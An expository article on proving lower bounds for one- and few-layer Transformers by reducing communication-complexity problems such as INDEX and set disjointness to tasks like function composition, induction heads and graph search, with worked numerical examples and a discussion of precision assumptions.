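# Proving limits on fixed-depth Transformers by simulating them with multi-party communication protocols

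## Transformers, communication protocols and the argument that links them

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and combines information across the sequence through an operation called attention. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and most large language models are Transformers. Some theorists study which tasks a Transformer of a given size cannot perform, however it is trained. One way to prove such limits uses communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that measures how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute something together. The proof divides the Transformer's input among imaginary parties and shows that they could reproduce the network's output by exchanging a limited number of bits. If the task provably requires more bits than that, the network cannot perform it.

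The tasks can be ordinary. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771, then asks for the birthday of Frédéric's father. Answering requires identifying the father before looking up his birthday. Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer cannot answer such questions reliably once the lists of facts are long compared with the size of the layer.

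### What a Transformer computes

The input is a sequence of n tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the network represents it as a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings pass through L layers, each of which replaces every embedding with a new one. Each layer consists of attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a position-wise network, which works on one token at a time.

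Attention takes place in H heads that operate side by side. For each token i, a head multiplies the embedding by three matrices, which training has fixed, and obtains three lists of d numbers: a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). To update token i, the head takes the inner product of q(i) with the key of each token j, meaning that it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights:

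a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)) / Σₜ exp(q(i)·k(t))

The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the head's output at token i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ a(i, j) v(j). For example, suppose d = 1 and three tokens have scores 0, 0 and ln 2 against some query. The exponentials are 1, 1 and 2, so the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the values are 4, 8 and 2, the output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The querying token receives only this number from the head, and many other triples of values would have produced it.

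The position-wise network (usually called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) computes token i's new embedding from the H outputs at that token. In real models it is an ordinary feed-forward network, but Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, allow it to be any function, however hard to compute. This makes their impossibility theorem stronger, since a task that is impossible for a Transformer with arbitrary position-wise functions is also impossible for one with ordinary networks. Their definition also covers details of real designs that would otherwise need separate treatment, such as residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), layer normalisation and mixture-of-experts layers.

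Under that assumption, only attention moves information between tokens, and the proofs count only the information it moves. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) justifies this choice by the proportions of real models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, accepted 2,048 tokens, and its position-wise networks worked on 12,288 numbers at a time, but each query and key in its attention heads had only 128 numbers.

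In a causal Transformer, which many papers call decoder-only, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the sums above run over positions up to i. In a bidirectional Transformer, or encoder, they run over all n tokens. Claude, Gemini and LLaMA are decoder-only models, while BERT, an early language model from Google, is an encoder. A causal model gives its answer at the last token, the only one that attends to the whole input.

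A computer stores each number with a finite number of bits, p. In proofs, p usually grows like the logarithm of n, which is about the number of bits needed to write a token's position (20 bits are enough for a million positions). A Transformer's bandwidth is Hdp, the number of heads H times the d numbers per head times the p bits per number. Chen and colleagues call a Transformer small if its bandwidth grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, as (log n)³ does, and large if its bandwidth is at least some fixed positive power of n, even one as low as n^0.1. The number of parameters depends on L, H, d and p but not on n, so one can ask what a network of nearly constant size can do as its input gets longer.

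### Players, protocols and transcripts

Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, describes the basic model, which Andrew Yao defined in 1979. Two players, Alice and Bob, want to compute a function f(x, y). Alice knows x and Bob knows y. Before they see their inputs, they agree on a protocol, a fixed set of rules for who sends which bits and when. A player's messages may depend only on that player's input and the messages so far. The transcript consists of all the bits the players send in one run.

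The players have unlimited computing power, and only the bits they exchange are counted. The cost of a protocol is the length of its longest transcript over all inputs, and the communication complexity of f is the lowest cost of any correct protocol. For some functions this is very small. If Bob wants to know whether x and y together contain an odd number of 1s, Alice can use a single bit to tell him whether x contains an odd number. For other functions, Alice can do no better than to send her entire input.

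In a one-way protocol, Alice sends one message and Bob then announces the answer. In a multi-round protocol, the messages go back and forth, which can greatly reduce the total communication. The definitions extend to three or more players, as the proofs for Transformers with several layers require.

A protocol can also be deterministic, meaning that the inputs determine every message, or randomised. In a randomised protocol the players may flip coins, and they must reach the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The exact figure matters little, because the players can raise it by repeating the protocol a constant number of times and taking a majority vote. Lower-bound proofs usually give the players a shared random string without counting it as communication. A bound that holds for these players also holds for players with private coins.

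### The INDEX problem

INDEX is the standard example of a problem that is hard in one direction. Alice holds a string x of M bits, Bob holds a position i between 1 and M, and Bob must output the i-th bit of x.

Alice can always send the whole string, which takes M bits, and no correct deterministic one-way protocol can always use fewer. Suppose that Alice always sends fewer than M bits. There are 2^M strings but, counting the empty message, only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(M−1) = 2^M − 1 possible messages. By the pigeonhole principle, Alice sends the same message for two different strings, x and x′. If Bob holds a position i where they differ, he sees the same message and the same i for both strings, so he gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

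With M = 3 there are eight strings. Suppose Alice sends only two bits, the first bit of x and then a bit that is 1 if the other two bits of x differ and 0 if they agree. She sends the same message, 01, for the strings 001 and 010. Bob can still answer correctly if he holds position 1, because both strings start with 0. If he holds position 2, the right answer is 0 for 001 and 1 for 010, and he cannot tell which string Alice has. Any other two-bit rule also fails for some pair of strings, because there are eight strings and only four messages.

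The same counting argument works when the entries are longer than one bit. Peng and colleagues use it for a table of n entries, each with n possible values. There are n^n such tables, so a message that lets Bob look up any entry must have at least n log₂ n bits.

Every randomised one-way protocol for INDEX with constant error needs a number of bits proportional to M, so randomness saves at most a constant factor. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) credits this result to Ablayev (1996) and to Kremer, Nisan and Ron (1999). The pigeonhole argument no longer suffices, since Alice can choose her message at random. Roughgarden's proof starts from a deterministic protocol in which Alice sends at most M/10 bits, and draws x and i at random. For each message, Bob's answers to the M possible positions form a string of M bits, so there are at most 2^(M/10) answer strings.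 Bob's chance of a mistake is the fraction of positions in which x differs from the answer string for Alice's message. At most M·2^(0.861M) strings differ from a given answer string in a quarter of the positions or fewer. Once M is about 300 or more, fewer than half of the 2^M possible strings are that close to at least one answer string. For every other x, Bob errs at least a quarter of the time, so his overall error is at least 1/8. A randomised protocol is a random choice among deterministic ones, so it also errs with probability at least 1/8 on some input. The bound on average error is useful for Transformers because it shows that a network fails on a sizeable share of inputs, whereas the pigeonhole proof shows only that it fails on at least one.

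All of this depends on Bob sending no messages. If he may speak first, he can send i and Alice can reply with one bit, which takes 21 bits in total for a million-bit string.

### From short protocols to limits on networks

The argument that turns such bounds into limits on Transformers has three steps, which *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) states as the standard strategy:

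1. A small Transformer gives the players a short protocol for the task.
2. The task needs a long protocol.
3. So no small Transformer performs the task.

The simplest case is a streaming algorithm, which reads its data once with limited memory. Alice runs the algorithm on her string and sends Bob the contents of its memory, and Bob continues the run with his index. An algorithm with s bits of memory thus gives a one-way protocol of s bits. A deterministic algorithm that solves INDEX needs at least M bits of memory.

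To simulate an attention layer, Alice and Bob divide the tokens between them. Each head's output is a ratio of two sums over tokens, so Alice can send her partial sums for each head, and Bob can add his own terms and finish the computation. Her message for one receiving token has at most 2Hdp bits. If H = 8, d = 64 and p = 16, the bandwidth Hdp is 8,192 and the message has at most 16,384 bits. Suppose the prompt lists a 20,000-bit table, then an index, then a fixed end marker at which the answer must appear. If the layer answered every such prompt correctly, it would give Alice and Bob a protocol for INDEX that is shorter than any correct protocol can be. The layer must therefore get some prompt wrong, whatever its weights.

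Alice can compute her terms only because the answer comes out at the end marker. Those terms depend on the query of the token that receives them, and she knows the marker's query because the marker is always the same. If the answer came out at the token that holds the index, Bob would first have to send her the query, and INDEX is easy once Bob may send messages. More generally, according to *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024), a recurrent network is subject to every one-way bound of this kind because, like a streaming algorithm, it carries a memory of fixed size along the sequence. A one-layer Transformer is in general subject only to bounds that also hold for two-way communication, but the INDEX bound still applies when the answering token contains no information about the index. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*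 (2026) uses this case to reduce INDEX to the task of finding a node's child in a graph with M edges, and concludes that the bandwidth of a one-layer Transformer must grow in proportion to M.

Bounds of this type are unconditional, meaning they rely on no unproved conjecture. Many other limits on Transformers are conditional. For instance, Peng and colleagues also show that Transformers with any fixed number of layers cannot solve certain logic problems, but only by assuming that two classes of problems solvable with little memory are different. The communication argument avoids such assumptions but describes the network less precisely. A player can encode a message in any way, while an attention head can only send weighted sums. Peng and colleagues observe that such bounds therefore often greatly overestimate what the machines they apply to can do, so a task that needs little communication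 may still be beyond a Transformer.

### Where the argument came from

Theorists used this form of argument on circuits long before Transformers existed. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a fixed number. Alice and Bob can evaluate one with little communication, because each adds up a part of the sum and they then need only compare two numbers. A circuit with few gates therefore gives a short protocol. Roychowdhury, Orlitsky and Siu (1994) used communication arguments to derive lower bounds on the size of threshold circuits, and Nisan (1994), in *The communication complexity of threshold gates*, obtained easy proofs of several such bounds by showing how few bits are needed to evaluate a gate. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) applied the reasoning to feed-forward neural networks. Loukas (2019), in *What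 graph neural networks cannot learn*, applied a related idea to graph neural networks, in which each node of a graph updates its state from its neighbours' messages. He treated the layers as rounds of a distributed algorithm, in which computers on a network exchange messages of limited size, so he could use impossibility theorems from that field. For example, to detect a cycle of a given odd length in a graph with n nodes, the depth of the network times its width must be at least of order n/log n. Loukas also let each layer compute any function of its input. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky brought communication bounds to attention in 2023. They noted that Loukas's results do not transfer directly, because the tokens of a Transformer can attend to one another whatever graph the input describes. Their proof divides the input to a single attention layer between two players. It shows that the layer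 cannot decide, for every number in a list of n, whether that number and some two others add up to a multiple of a fixed modulus, unless the bandwidth is at least of order n/log log n.

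## Turning one attention layer into a protocol

Players who hold different tokens can each add up their own part of the two sums in a head's output. Write t for the token at which the answer must appear, and w(j) = exp(q(t)·k(j)) for the weight of token j before normalisation. The head's output at t is

Σⱼ w(j) v(j) / Σⱼ w(j)

The players reproduce it in four steps.

1. They divide the tokens among themselves. All of them know the network's matrices, and before the first layer a token's embedding depends only on the token and its position. Each player can therefore compute the keys and values of the tokens in his or her part.
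2. The player who holds t announces its query, which consists of d numbers for each head.
3. Every other player computes the weights of his or her own tokens against that query. For each head, the player returns the weighted sum of the values (d numbers) and the sum of the weights (one number).
4. The holder of t adds the terms for his or her own tokens, divides one sum by the other, and applies the position-wise network to the results of all heads.

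For example, suppose that in a head with d = 1, one player holds two tokens with weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20. That player sends the weighted sum, 1·10 + 3·20 = 70, and the total weight, 1 + 3 = 4. The receiver's own token has weight 1 and value 5, so the receiver computes (70 + 5)/(4 + 1) = 15. Direct calculation with the normalised weights 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 gives the same result, 2 + 12 + 1 = 15. The sender's average alone, 70/4 = 17.5, would not be enough, because tokens with weights 100 and 300 and the same values also average 17.5, but the output would then be 7,005/401, or about 17.47.

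Each sender transmits d + 1 numbers of p bits for each of H heads, a total of H(d+1)p bits regardless of how many tokens the sender holds. This is at most twice the bandwidth Hdp, and less than 1% above it for d = 128. The count assumes that each sum fits into p bits; a careful treatment of rounding changes it by a constant or a very slowly growing factor. The announcement in step 2 takes another Hdp bits in the opposite direction. Many proofs avoid this announcement by choosing hard inputs in which every player already knows the answering token and hence its query.

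The smallest case has one head and d = 1, so the sender transmits two numbers, or 2p bits. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) applies this simulation to deciding whether two strings of m bits are equal. A deterministic protocol for this problem needs at least m bits, so a layer of this size needs about m/2 bits of precision. For strings of 100 bits, the theorem rules out 49 bits of precision, and the same paper constructs a layer that succeeds with 51, so the bound is almost tight here. The bound applies to layers that are right on every input, because randomized protocols that may occasionally err can compare strings with far fewer bits. Recognising palindromes is also hard, since a layer that can do it can test whether two strings are equal when one is written backwards. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite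 precision*, notes that a single layer therefore needs a dimension or a precision of at least some fixed power of n to recognise them.

### Composing two functions

Peng and colleagues applied the simulation to prompts like the one about Chopin's father. The prompt lists the values of a function g (say, each person's father) and a function f (each person's birthday), then ends with a query x. The layer must output f(g(x)) at the token that names x. In the theorem, g and f each have D possible arguments and D possible results (Peng and colleagues write n for D), and the number of tokens in the prompt is a small multiple of D.

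The proof has three players. Faye holds the part of the prompt that describes f, Grace holds the part that describes g, and Xavier holds the query x. Faye and Grace also know x, so they can compute the answering token's attention query. Both can send messages to Xavier but not to each other, and only the bits Faye sends are counted.

Grace can send Xavier any amount of information for free, and the only thing he needs from her is the value g(x). He then has to look up one entry of Faye's table. Faye does not know g, so she cannot tell which entry he needs. This is the INDEX problem with entries of log₂ D bits, and the pigeonhole argument shows that Faye must send at least D log₂ D bits. If the layer composed every pair of functions correctly, the simulation would let Faye manage with H(d+1)p bits. So a single layer cannot solve the task if

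H(d+1)p < D log₂ D

The function g contributes little to the difficulty. It serves to hide from Faye which entry of f matters, even though she knows the token at which the answer appears. Peng and colleagues point out that a single function suffices if the answer must appear at a token other than the one that names the query. Suppose a prompt lists the birthplaces of many famous people, ends with "where was Einstein born?" and requires the answer at the last token. That token is the same whoever the question is about, so the holder of the birthplaces again has to send a message that covers all of them.

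Peng and colleagues also bound how often the layer fails when f and g are random. Let R = D log₂ D − H(d+1)p be the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short.

- The D entries of f are independent, so a message of B bits carries at most B bits of information about all of them together, and on average at most B/D bits about one entry.
- Before the message, Xavier's uncertainty about the entry he needs is log₂ D bits. Grace's table is random and independent of Faye's message, so he needs each entry with equal probability. After the message, at least log₂ D − B/D = R/D bits of uncertainty remain on average.
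- Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the uncertainty of someone who guesses well. If Xavier errs with probability δ, it is at most h(δ) + δ log₂ D, where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ.
- So h(δ) + δ log₂ D ≥ R/D. For tables with more than about 50 entries, h(δ) is at most 2δ log₂ D whenever R is at least one bit, and this gives δ ≥ R/(3D log₂ D).

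Some assumption about f is necessary here, because Faye could describe a constant f in a few bits. For other distributions, the entropy of f replaces D log₂ D.

The lemma about the players is nearly optimal. If Faye uses her bits for the first entries of her table and omits the rest, Xavier errs only when he needs a missing entry. His error is then at most about R/(D log₂ D), three times the lower bound. An attention layer may do much worse because it cannot use such a convenient encoding.

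A second layer removes the obstacle because the first can bring g(x) to the answering token, whose query in the second layer then selects the right entry of f. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues observe in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) that two layers solve the task, and they prove by a different method that one small layer fails even with unlimited precision.

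### The size at which the bound takes effect

For example, in a layer with 64 heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16 bits per number, Faye's message has 64 × 129 × 16 = 132,096 bits. For D = 10,000, the table has 10,000 × 13.29 ≈ 132,900 bits, slightly more than the message. The theorem therefore applies to this layer when there are roughly 10,000 values or more.

At that threshold, R is about 780 bits and the lower bound on the error is only 0.2%. The bound rises to 18% for D = 20,000 and approaches but never exceeds one third as D grows. The corresponding prompts are long, since two functions on 10,000 values take 20,000 facts, or 160,000 tokens at eight tokens per fact.

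When entries have fewer possible values, the table must be longer before the bound applies. If f maps people to birthdays, with 366 equally likely dates, each entry has about 8.5 bits, and the threshold is about 15,500 people.

### Repeated tokens and children in a graph

Researchers who study how language models work internally often find induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the input. Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) documented how common they are. The associated task is to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. For example, after "A B C A", the answer is B.

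Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, showed that one layer can do this only if its bandwidth grows in proportion to n, even when the sequence contains just three different symbols. They reduce INDEX to the task. Alice holds k bits and Bob holds a position. They write a sequence of k pairs followed by a question mark. The second member of each pair is one of Alice's bits. The first member is a question mark in the pair at Bob's position and 0 in all others. If Alice holds 1, 0, 1 and Bob holds position 2, the sequence is

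0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The last token is a question mark, and the previous question mark comes before Alice's second bit. So the correct output is 0, the bit Bob wants.

Both players know the last token, so the simulation is a one-way protocol. Alice must send at least k bits, and the sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so the bandwidth must be at least a constant times n. By the plain count, the layer with 132,096 bits fails once the sequence has more than about 264,000 tokens. The threshold is higher than for composition because each pair of tokens carries only one bit of Alice's string.

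If Alice's message has at most k/10 bits and k is at least a few hundred, Roughgarden's bound on average error implies that the layer gets at least an eighth of these sequences wrong when the players' inputs are random.

The failure has a simple cause. Bob's question mark shows which of Alice's bits is wanted, but in a single layer the key of her bit cannot depend on the token before it. Two layers with one head each get around this. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, describe the standard construction:

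1. In the first layer, every token attends to its predecessor and stores a copy of it.
2. In the second layer, the last token attends to the positions whose stored predecessor equals the last token, and reads off the token at each of them.

In the example, only the fourth token follows a question mark, and its value is 0. If the last token had occurred several times before, this version would average over what followed each occurrence, but in the hard sequences it has only one earlier occurrence. The construction needs a head dimension of 3S + 2 for S symbols, which is 11 here. For alphabets of up to n symbols, Sanford and colleagues cite two-layer solutions with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and a precision of order log n. Adding one layer thus reduces the necessary bandwidth from order n to order log n. Bietti and colleagues (2023) found that one-layer Transformers struggled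 to learn the task on their data, while two-layer ones learned it.

Finding a node's child in a directed graph is a similar task. The prompt lists M edges, each as a source, a target and a marker, and ends with a query node that has exactly one outgoing edge. The layer must output the target of that edge. This is the first step of a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as possible before backing up. The INDEX reduction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* resembles the one for induction heads. Alice's bits determine the targets, and Bob selects the edge he wants by making the query node its source.

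Two requirements make the encoding harder than for induction heads: all edges must be different, and the graph should have as few nodes as possible, so that the bound is strong in terms of nodes. The proof arranges the M edges in a square grid. The row of an edge determines its usual source, and the column, together with Alice's bit, determines its target. Suppose M = 4, and the edges have the grid positions (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). There are two row nodes a₁ and a₂, four column nodes b₁,₀, b₁,₁, b₂,₀ and b₂,₁, and the query node q. If Alice holds 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob holds position 3, the edges are

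a₁ → b₁,₁, a₁ → b₂,₀, q → b₁,₀, a₂ → b₂,₁

The only child of q is b₁,₀. Its second index is 0, which is Alice's third bit.

Alice holds the target tokens and Bob holds everything else. The last token is always q, so she can again send her sums without waiting for him, which gives the bound of order M. About 3√M nodes are enough for M edges, so on dense graphs the bandwidth must grow with the square of the number of nodes. By the plain count, a layer with 132,096 bits fails on some graph with 1,100 nodes and about 134,000 edges. The proof uses only the fact that a head adds up one term per token, so it also covers layers that replace the exponential with any other function of the score, with or without normalisation.

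Two layers can carry out the whole depth-first search with a bandwidth of order N log N for N nodes. The paper compares only bandwidth and claims no advantage in running time or number of parameters. In either case, the prompt length for a dense graph is proportional to N² tokens.

### Matching three or more tokens

INDEX is easy when both players may send messages, so lower bounds for that setting usually come from set disjointness. Each player holds a subset of the numbers 1 to s, and they must decide whether the two subsets have an element in common. Every deterministic protocol needs at least s bits, however often the players take turns.

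Sanford and colleagues reduced this problem to matching three tokens, which means deciding, for each of n numbers, whether it and two numbers at other positions sum to a multiple of a fixed modulus. In the hard inputs, the first number is 0, so the first output depends on whether two of the remaining numbers cancel, meaning that they sum to a multiple of the modulus. Alice fills the first half of the remaining positions and Bob fills the second half. Each possible element has its own number i, starting at 2 so that a 1 never cancels with another number. Alice writes i if the element is in her set, Bob writes the modulus minus i if it is in his, and each writes 1 otherwise.

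Take three elements, the modulus 8, and i = 2, 3, 4. If Alice holds elements 1 and 3 and Bob holds elements 2 and 3, the list is

0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 5, 4

The first number has a match because 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. The two 4s stand for the common element 3. If Bob's set did not contain element 3, the last number would be 1, and no two of the numbers after the 0 would add up to a multiple of 8.

The players simulate the layer at the first token, which they both know, with a variant of the protocol that settles the total weight first:

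1. For each head, Alice sends the logarithm of her sum of weights.
2. Bob adds his own weights and returns the logarithm of the total.
3. Alice divides her weighted sum of values by the total and sends the result.
4. Bob adds his share and applies the position-wise network.

With the numbers from the first example, Alice would send Bob the weight 4, Bob would return 5, and Alice would send 70/5 = 14, to which Bob adds 5/5 = 1. This order helps the proof because Alice never sends a weighted sum larger than her largest value, whereas the sums of raw exponentials can be enormous. The protocol takes on the order of Hdp log log n bits, where the factor log log n allows for rounding. The sets have s = (n − 1)/2 possible elements, which gives the bound of order n/log log n.

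Matching two tokens is far easier, and Sanford and colleagues do it with a single head of dimension 3. The head places each number x on a circle at the angle 2πx/M, where M is the modulus, and the score of two tokens is a large constant times cos(2π(x + y)/M). This score is highest when x + y is a multiple of M. An extra blank token receives this maximum score from every query. Ordinary tokens have value 1 and the blank token has value 0. A number without a partner attends almost entirely to the blank token, so its output is close to 0. A number with β partners divides its attention between them and the blank token, so its output is about β/(β + 1), which is at least 1/2. The position-wise network only has to distinguish these two cases.

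This also gives a two-layer solution for the hard inputs of the three-token task. Since the first number is 0, it has a match exactly when two of the others cancel. The first layer finds such pairs, and in the second layer the first token checks whether any exist. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that no Transformer can solve the unrestricted task if its heads, dimension, precision and depth are all small compared with n, but they give only a heuristic argument. The one-layer proof does not settle this, because the inputs it uses are much easier than general ones.

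*Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* extends the one-layer bound to matches of k tokens for every fixed k of at least 3. The proof divides the tokens among k − 1 players and uses a version of disjointness in which the players must decide whether all their sets share an element. It only sketches how to encode these sets as numbers. The bandwidth bound is of order n/log log n for fixed k, but it weakens quickly as k grows because the communication bound shrinks by a factor exponential in k. The paper leaves open whether this loss is avoidable.

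Padding the three-token inputs avoids it. The padding adds k − 3 helper tokens, each equal to a number B larger than any sum of k − 1 of the players' own numbers, and changes the first token from 0 to −(k − 3)B. With a modulus larger than kB, a match of k different positions that includes the first must use every helper token, because nothing else can cancel −(k − 3)B. The two remaining tokens must then cancel each other, as before. Alice and Bob both know the helper tokens, so the two-player argument applies unchanged and gives a bound of order (n − k)/log log n.

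The same paper reports that a one-layer attention model could hardly learn the parity of three or more hidden bits among 12. This does not test the theorem, which concerns growth as the input gets longer and rules nothing out at 12 tokens. The paper acknowledges this and attributes part of the failure to trained attention models' tendency to favour simple functions.

In all of these proofs the long message contains sums of values, but it can also be a query. In the sparse averaging task of Sanford and colleagues, a token lists q positions and the layer must output the average of the data stored there. Alice holds the token with the list, and Bob holds the data. For each element i of a disjointness problem with q elements, Bob stores −1 at position 2i. At position 2i − 1 he stores +1 if i is in his set and −1 otherwise. Alice lists position 2i − 1 if i is in her set and position 2i if it is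 not. The average is −1 exactly when the sets are disjoint. Alice only has to send her token's query, which has dp bits for a single head, and Bob can do the rest. So dp must be at least of order q for a head to approximate the average closely. A head dimension of order q log n is enough when each stored item is a single number, so the bound is nearly tight.

### The ceiling on one-layer bounds

A player can always send their entire input, so no communication bound can exceed the length of that input in bits. Communication bounds therefore cannot show, for example, that a task needs a bandwidth of n² when the prompt has only n tokens of a few bits each. The bounds for composition, induction heads and child-finding already match the input length up to a constant factor.

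Counting arguments can give higher lower bounds, but they don't identify a specific hard task. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads in a single layer, even with unlimited dimension and precision. The result requires that the answer come from a simple threshold on the heads' outputs. Without this restriction, a single head with unlimited precision could pack the entire input into one number, and an arbitrary position-wise function could then compute anything from it.

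## What the bit count assumes

The argument that turns an attention layer into a protocol with H(d+1)p bits per sender makes four assumptions:

1. Every number that a player sends fits into p bits.
2. The players know all the weights and position-wise functions, which can be arbitrary.
3. Only attention moves information between tokens, whatever other components the layer has.
4. The layer gives the right answer on every input.

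### Sums that fit into p bits

The p in the count is the precision of the sums a head computes. The precision of the stored weights does not matter because the players know the weights in advance. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) point out in *Every Bit Counts* that many model compression methods round the stored numbers but often still compute in regular precision. A model with 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic has p = 16.

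The assumption is harder to justify for exponentials, because exp(s) has about 1.44·s binary digits before the point. In the head that matches pairs of tokens, the scores reach M² ln(6n), where M is the modulus, which is about 8.7 million when M = n = 1,000. A score that large needs 24 bits before the point, but its exponential needs about 12.6 million.

Sanford and colleagues' protocol for three-token matching avoids such numbers by using logarithms. The extra factor of log log n is small: log₂ log₂ n is about 4.3 for a million tokens. In their proof, they state this allowance for rounding but do not derive how the remaining error affects the output.

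*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* assumes a model in which each term in a head's sums is a p-bit fixed-point number, with a set number of binary digits after the point. The sum of T such terms can be stored without rounding in p + ⌈log₂ T⌉ bits, which is 36 bits for p = 16 and T = 1 million tokens.

Chen and colleagues count each partial sum as a p-bit number and assume that p is at least log n. The extra ⌈log₂ T⌉ bits then at most roughly double the message, which doesn't affect a theorem about powers of n. The increase is proportionally larger at low precision. With 4-bit terms and a million tokens, an exact sum has 24 bits, six times p.

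The players must also round as the layer does. Suppose the arithmetic keeps three significant binary digits and drops the rest, and the layer adds 2, 1.25 and 1.75 from left to right. The first sum, 3.25, becomes 3, and adding 1.75 gives 4.75, which becomes 4. If one player holds the last two numbers and adds them first, the subtotal is 3 and the final result is 5. The position-wise function is arbitrary and may give different outputs for 4 and 5, so the players could announce the wrong answer.

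These three numbers come from Chakrabarti and colleagues, who define the layer to add from left to right and give Alice the first tokens. She sends her running total and Bob continues from it, so the two reproduce every rounding step. If the hardware adds in a balanced tree instead, Alice can send the subtotals of the complete branches that her tokens fill, at most log₂ n of them.

With more than two players, a player whose tokens are in the middle of the sequence cannot start adding without the running total from the earlier tokens. The three-player proof for function composition can avoid this problem if the prompt lists f first, because Grace's messages do not count toward the communication total and she can send her terms one by one. In general, proofs with several players need sums that come out the same however the terms are grouped, such as exact sums with the extra bits.

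### The precision needed to compare two strings

Chakrabarti and colleagues use the simulation to study precision. Their task is to decide whether two m-bit strings y and z are equal, given that y is not larger than z when both are read as binary numbers. The layer again has one head with a single number per value, so Alice sends 2p bits. She needs at least m bits, so p must be at least m/2. The guarantee that y ≤ z does not lower this bound, because if two strings y < y′ led to the same message, Bob could not tell them apart when he holds y′.

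A construction that comes within one bit of this bound uses both transmitted sums. It uses the numerator of the head's output to compare the first halves of the strings and the denominator to compare the second halves. For example, if m = 5, p = 4 and y = z = 10110, the first three bits are 101, or 5, and the last two are 10, or 2.

- The numerator is 7 − 5 + 5 = 7. The 7 comes from a fixed extra token and is the largest number that fits into four bits with a sign.
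- For the denominator, the head flips the last two bits of y, which gives 01, or 1. It adds the last two bits of z and a constant 1/2, for a total of 1 + 2 + 1/2 = 3.5.
- The output is 7/3.5 = 2, as it is for every pair of equal strings.

If z is 10111 instead, the denominator is 4.5 and the output is about 1.56. If the first three bits of z form a larger number, the numerator exceeds 7 and overflows to infinity, and the position-wise network can detect the overflow.

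Chakrabarti and colleagues close the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds by repeating the first bit of each string and adding fixed tokens. For every p, the minimum precision at which a layer can compare strings of 2p − 1 bits is p bits, so strings of 99 bits need 50 bits of precision. The result is exact for this number format, including its rule that an overflow becomes infinity.

They also trained a small one-layer model on equality and then rounded it to lower precision. By their count, its message has 10p bits. At full precision, its accuracy was above 99% for all lengths from 15 to 100 bits. For 100-bit strings, accuracy fell to 95% at 12 bits of precision, 94% at 8, 71% at 6 and 59% at 4. Guessing gives 50%. These are averages over ten runs that varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 to 21 points.

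The drop in accuracy does not follow the theorem's threshold, although Chakrabarti and colleagues see it as agreement with the theory. The bound first applies between 12 and 8 bits, where accuracy hardly changed. Rounding damages trained weights at precisions well above those at which the theorem rules out the task. For 15-bit strings, accuracy fell to 72% at 4 bits, although the model's 40-bit message is more than long enough.

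### Arbitrary functions and other components

The players have unlimited computing power, so the position-wise functions can compute anything without adding to the bit count. Sanford and colleagues justify this by noting that large enough feed-forward networks can approximate very general functions. The weights are also unrestricted, and if several settings work, the players use the first in some fixed order.

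The simulation allows the weights to differ between positions, because the holder of token j applies the key and value matrices for position j and the message stays the same length. The weights can also be entirely different for each input length. The impossibility theorems therefore cover networks that nobody could train or store, but this generality is an obstacle to proving limits on bidirectional models.

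The method cannot measure difficulty within a single token. For example, if the prompt is a single token encoding a large number and the task is to factor it, the communication bound is zero.

Constructions that show what a layer can do are more convincing when they use simple functions. The two-token matching head needs an output network with only two ReLU units, each computing max(0, x) for a weighted sum x. The construction for sparse averaging instead uses a position-wise network that works as a look-up table.

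Most other components of a real Transformer act on one token at a time, so they add no communication:

- **Positional encodings** are functions of a token and its position, and each player knows both for his or her own tokens.
- **Residual connections** need only a token's old embedding, which the player who holds the token already has. The formal model of Sanford and colleagues has no residual connections, but an extra head in which each token attends almost only to itself has the same effect.
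- **Layer normalisation** rescales the numbers in one embedding.
- **Mixture-of-experts layers** choose one or more of several networks for each token. If the choice depends only on that token's embedding, it is part of the position-wise function.

The condition in the last item can fail in some mixture-of-experts designs. These designs limit how many tokens each network may process, so the treatment of one token can depend on the others. A proof for such a design would also have to count the information this dependence requires.

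### Correct on every input or on most inputs

Chen and colleagues prove their bound for deterministic protocols that are correct on every input, so it guarantees only that a Transformer below the bound fails on at least one prompt, out of what may be an enormous number.

A bound on average error needs a probability distribution over inputs under which every short protocol is often wrong. For function composition, Peng and colleagues use random functions. For set disjointness, a classical theorem shows that randomised protocols also need bits in proportion to the size of the sets, so the reduction to three-token matching extends to layers that err with a small constant probability. These inputs are random tables or specially built lists, so the error rates do not carry over to ordinary prompts.

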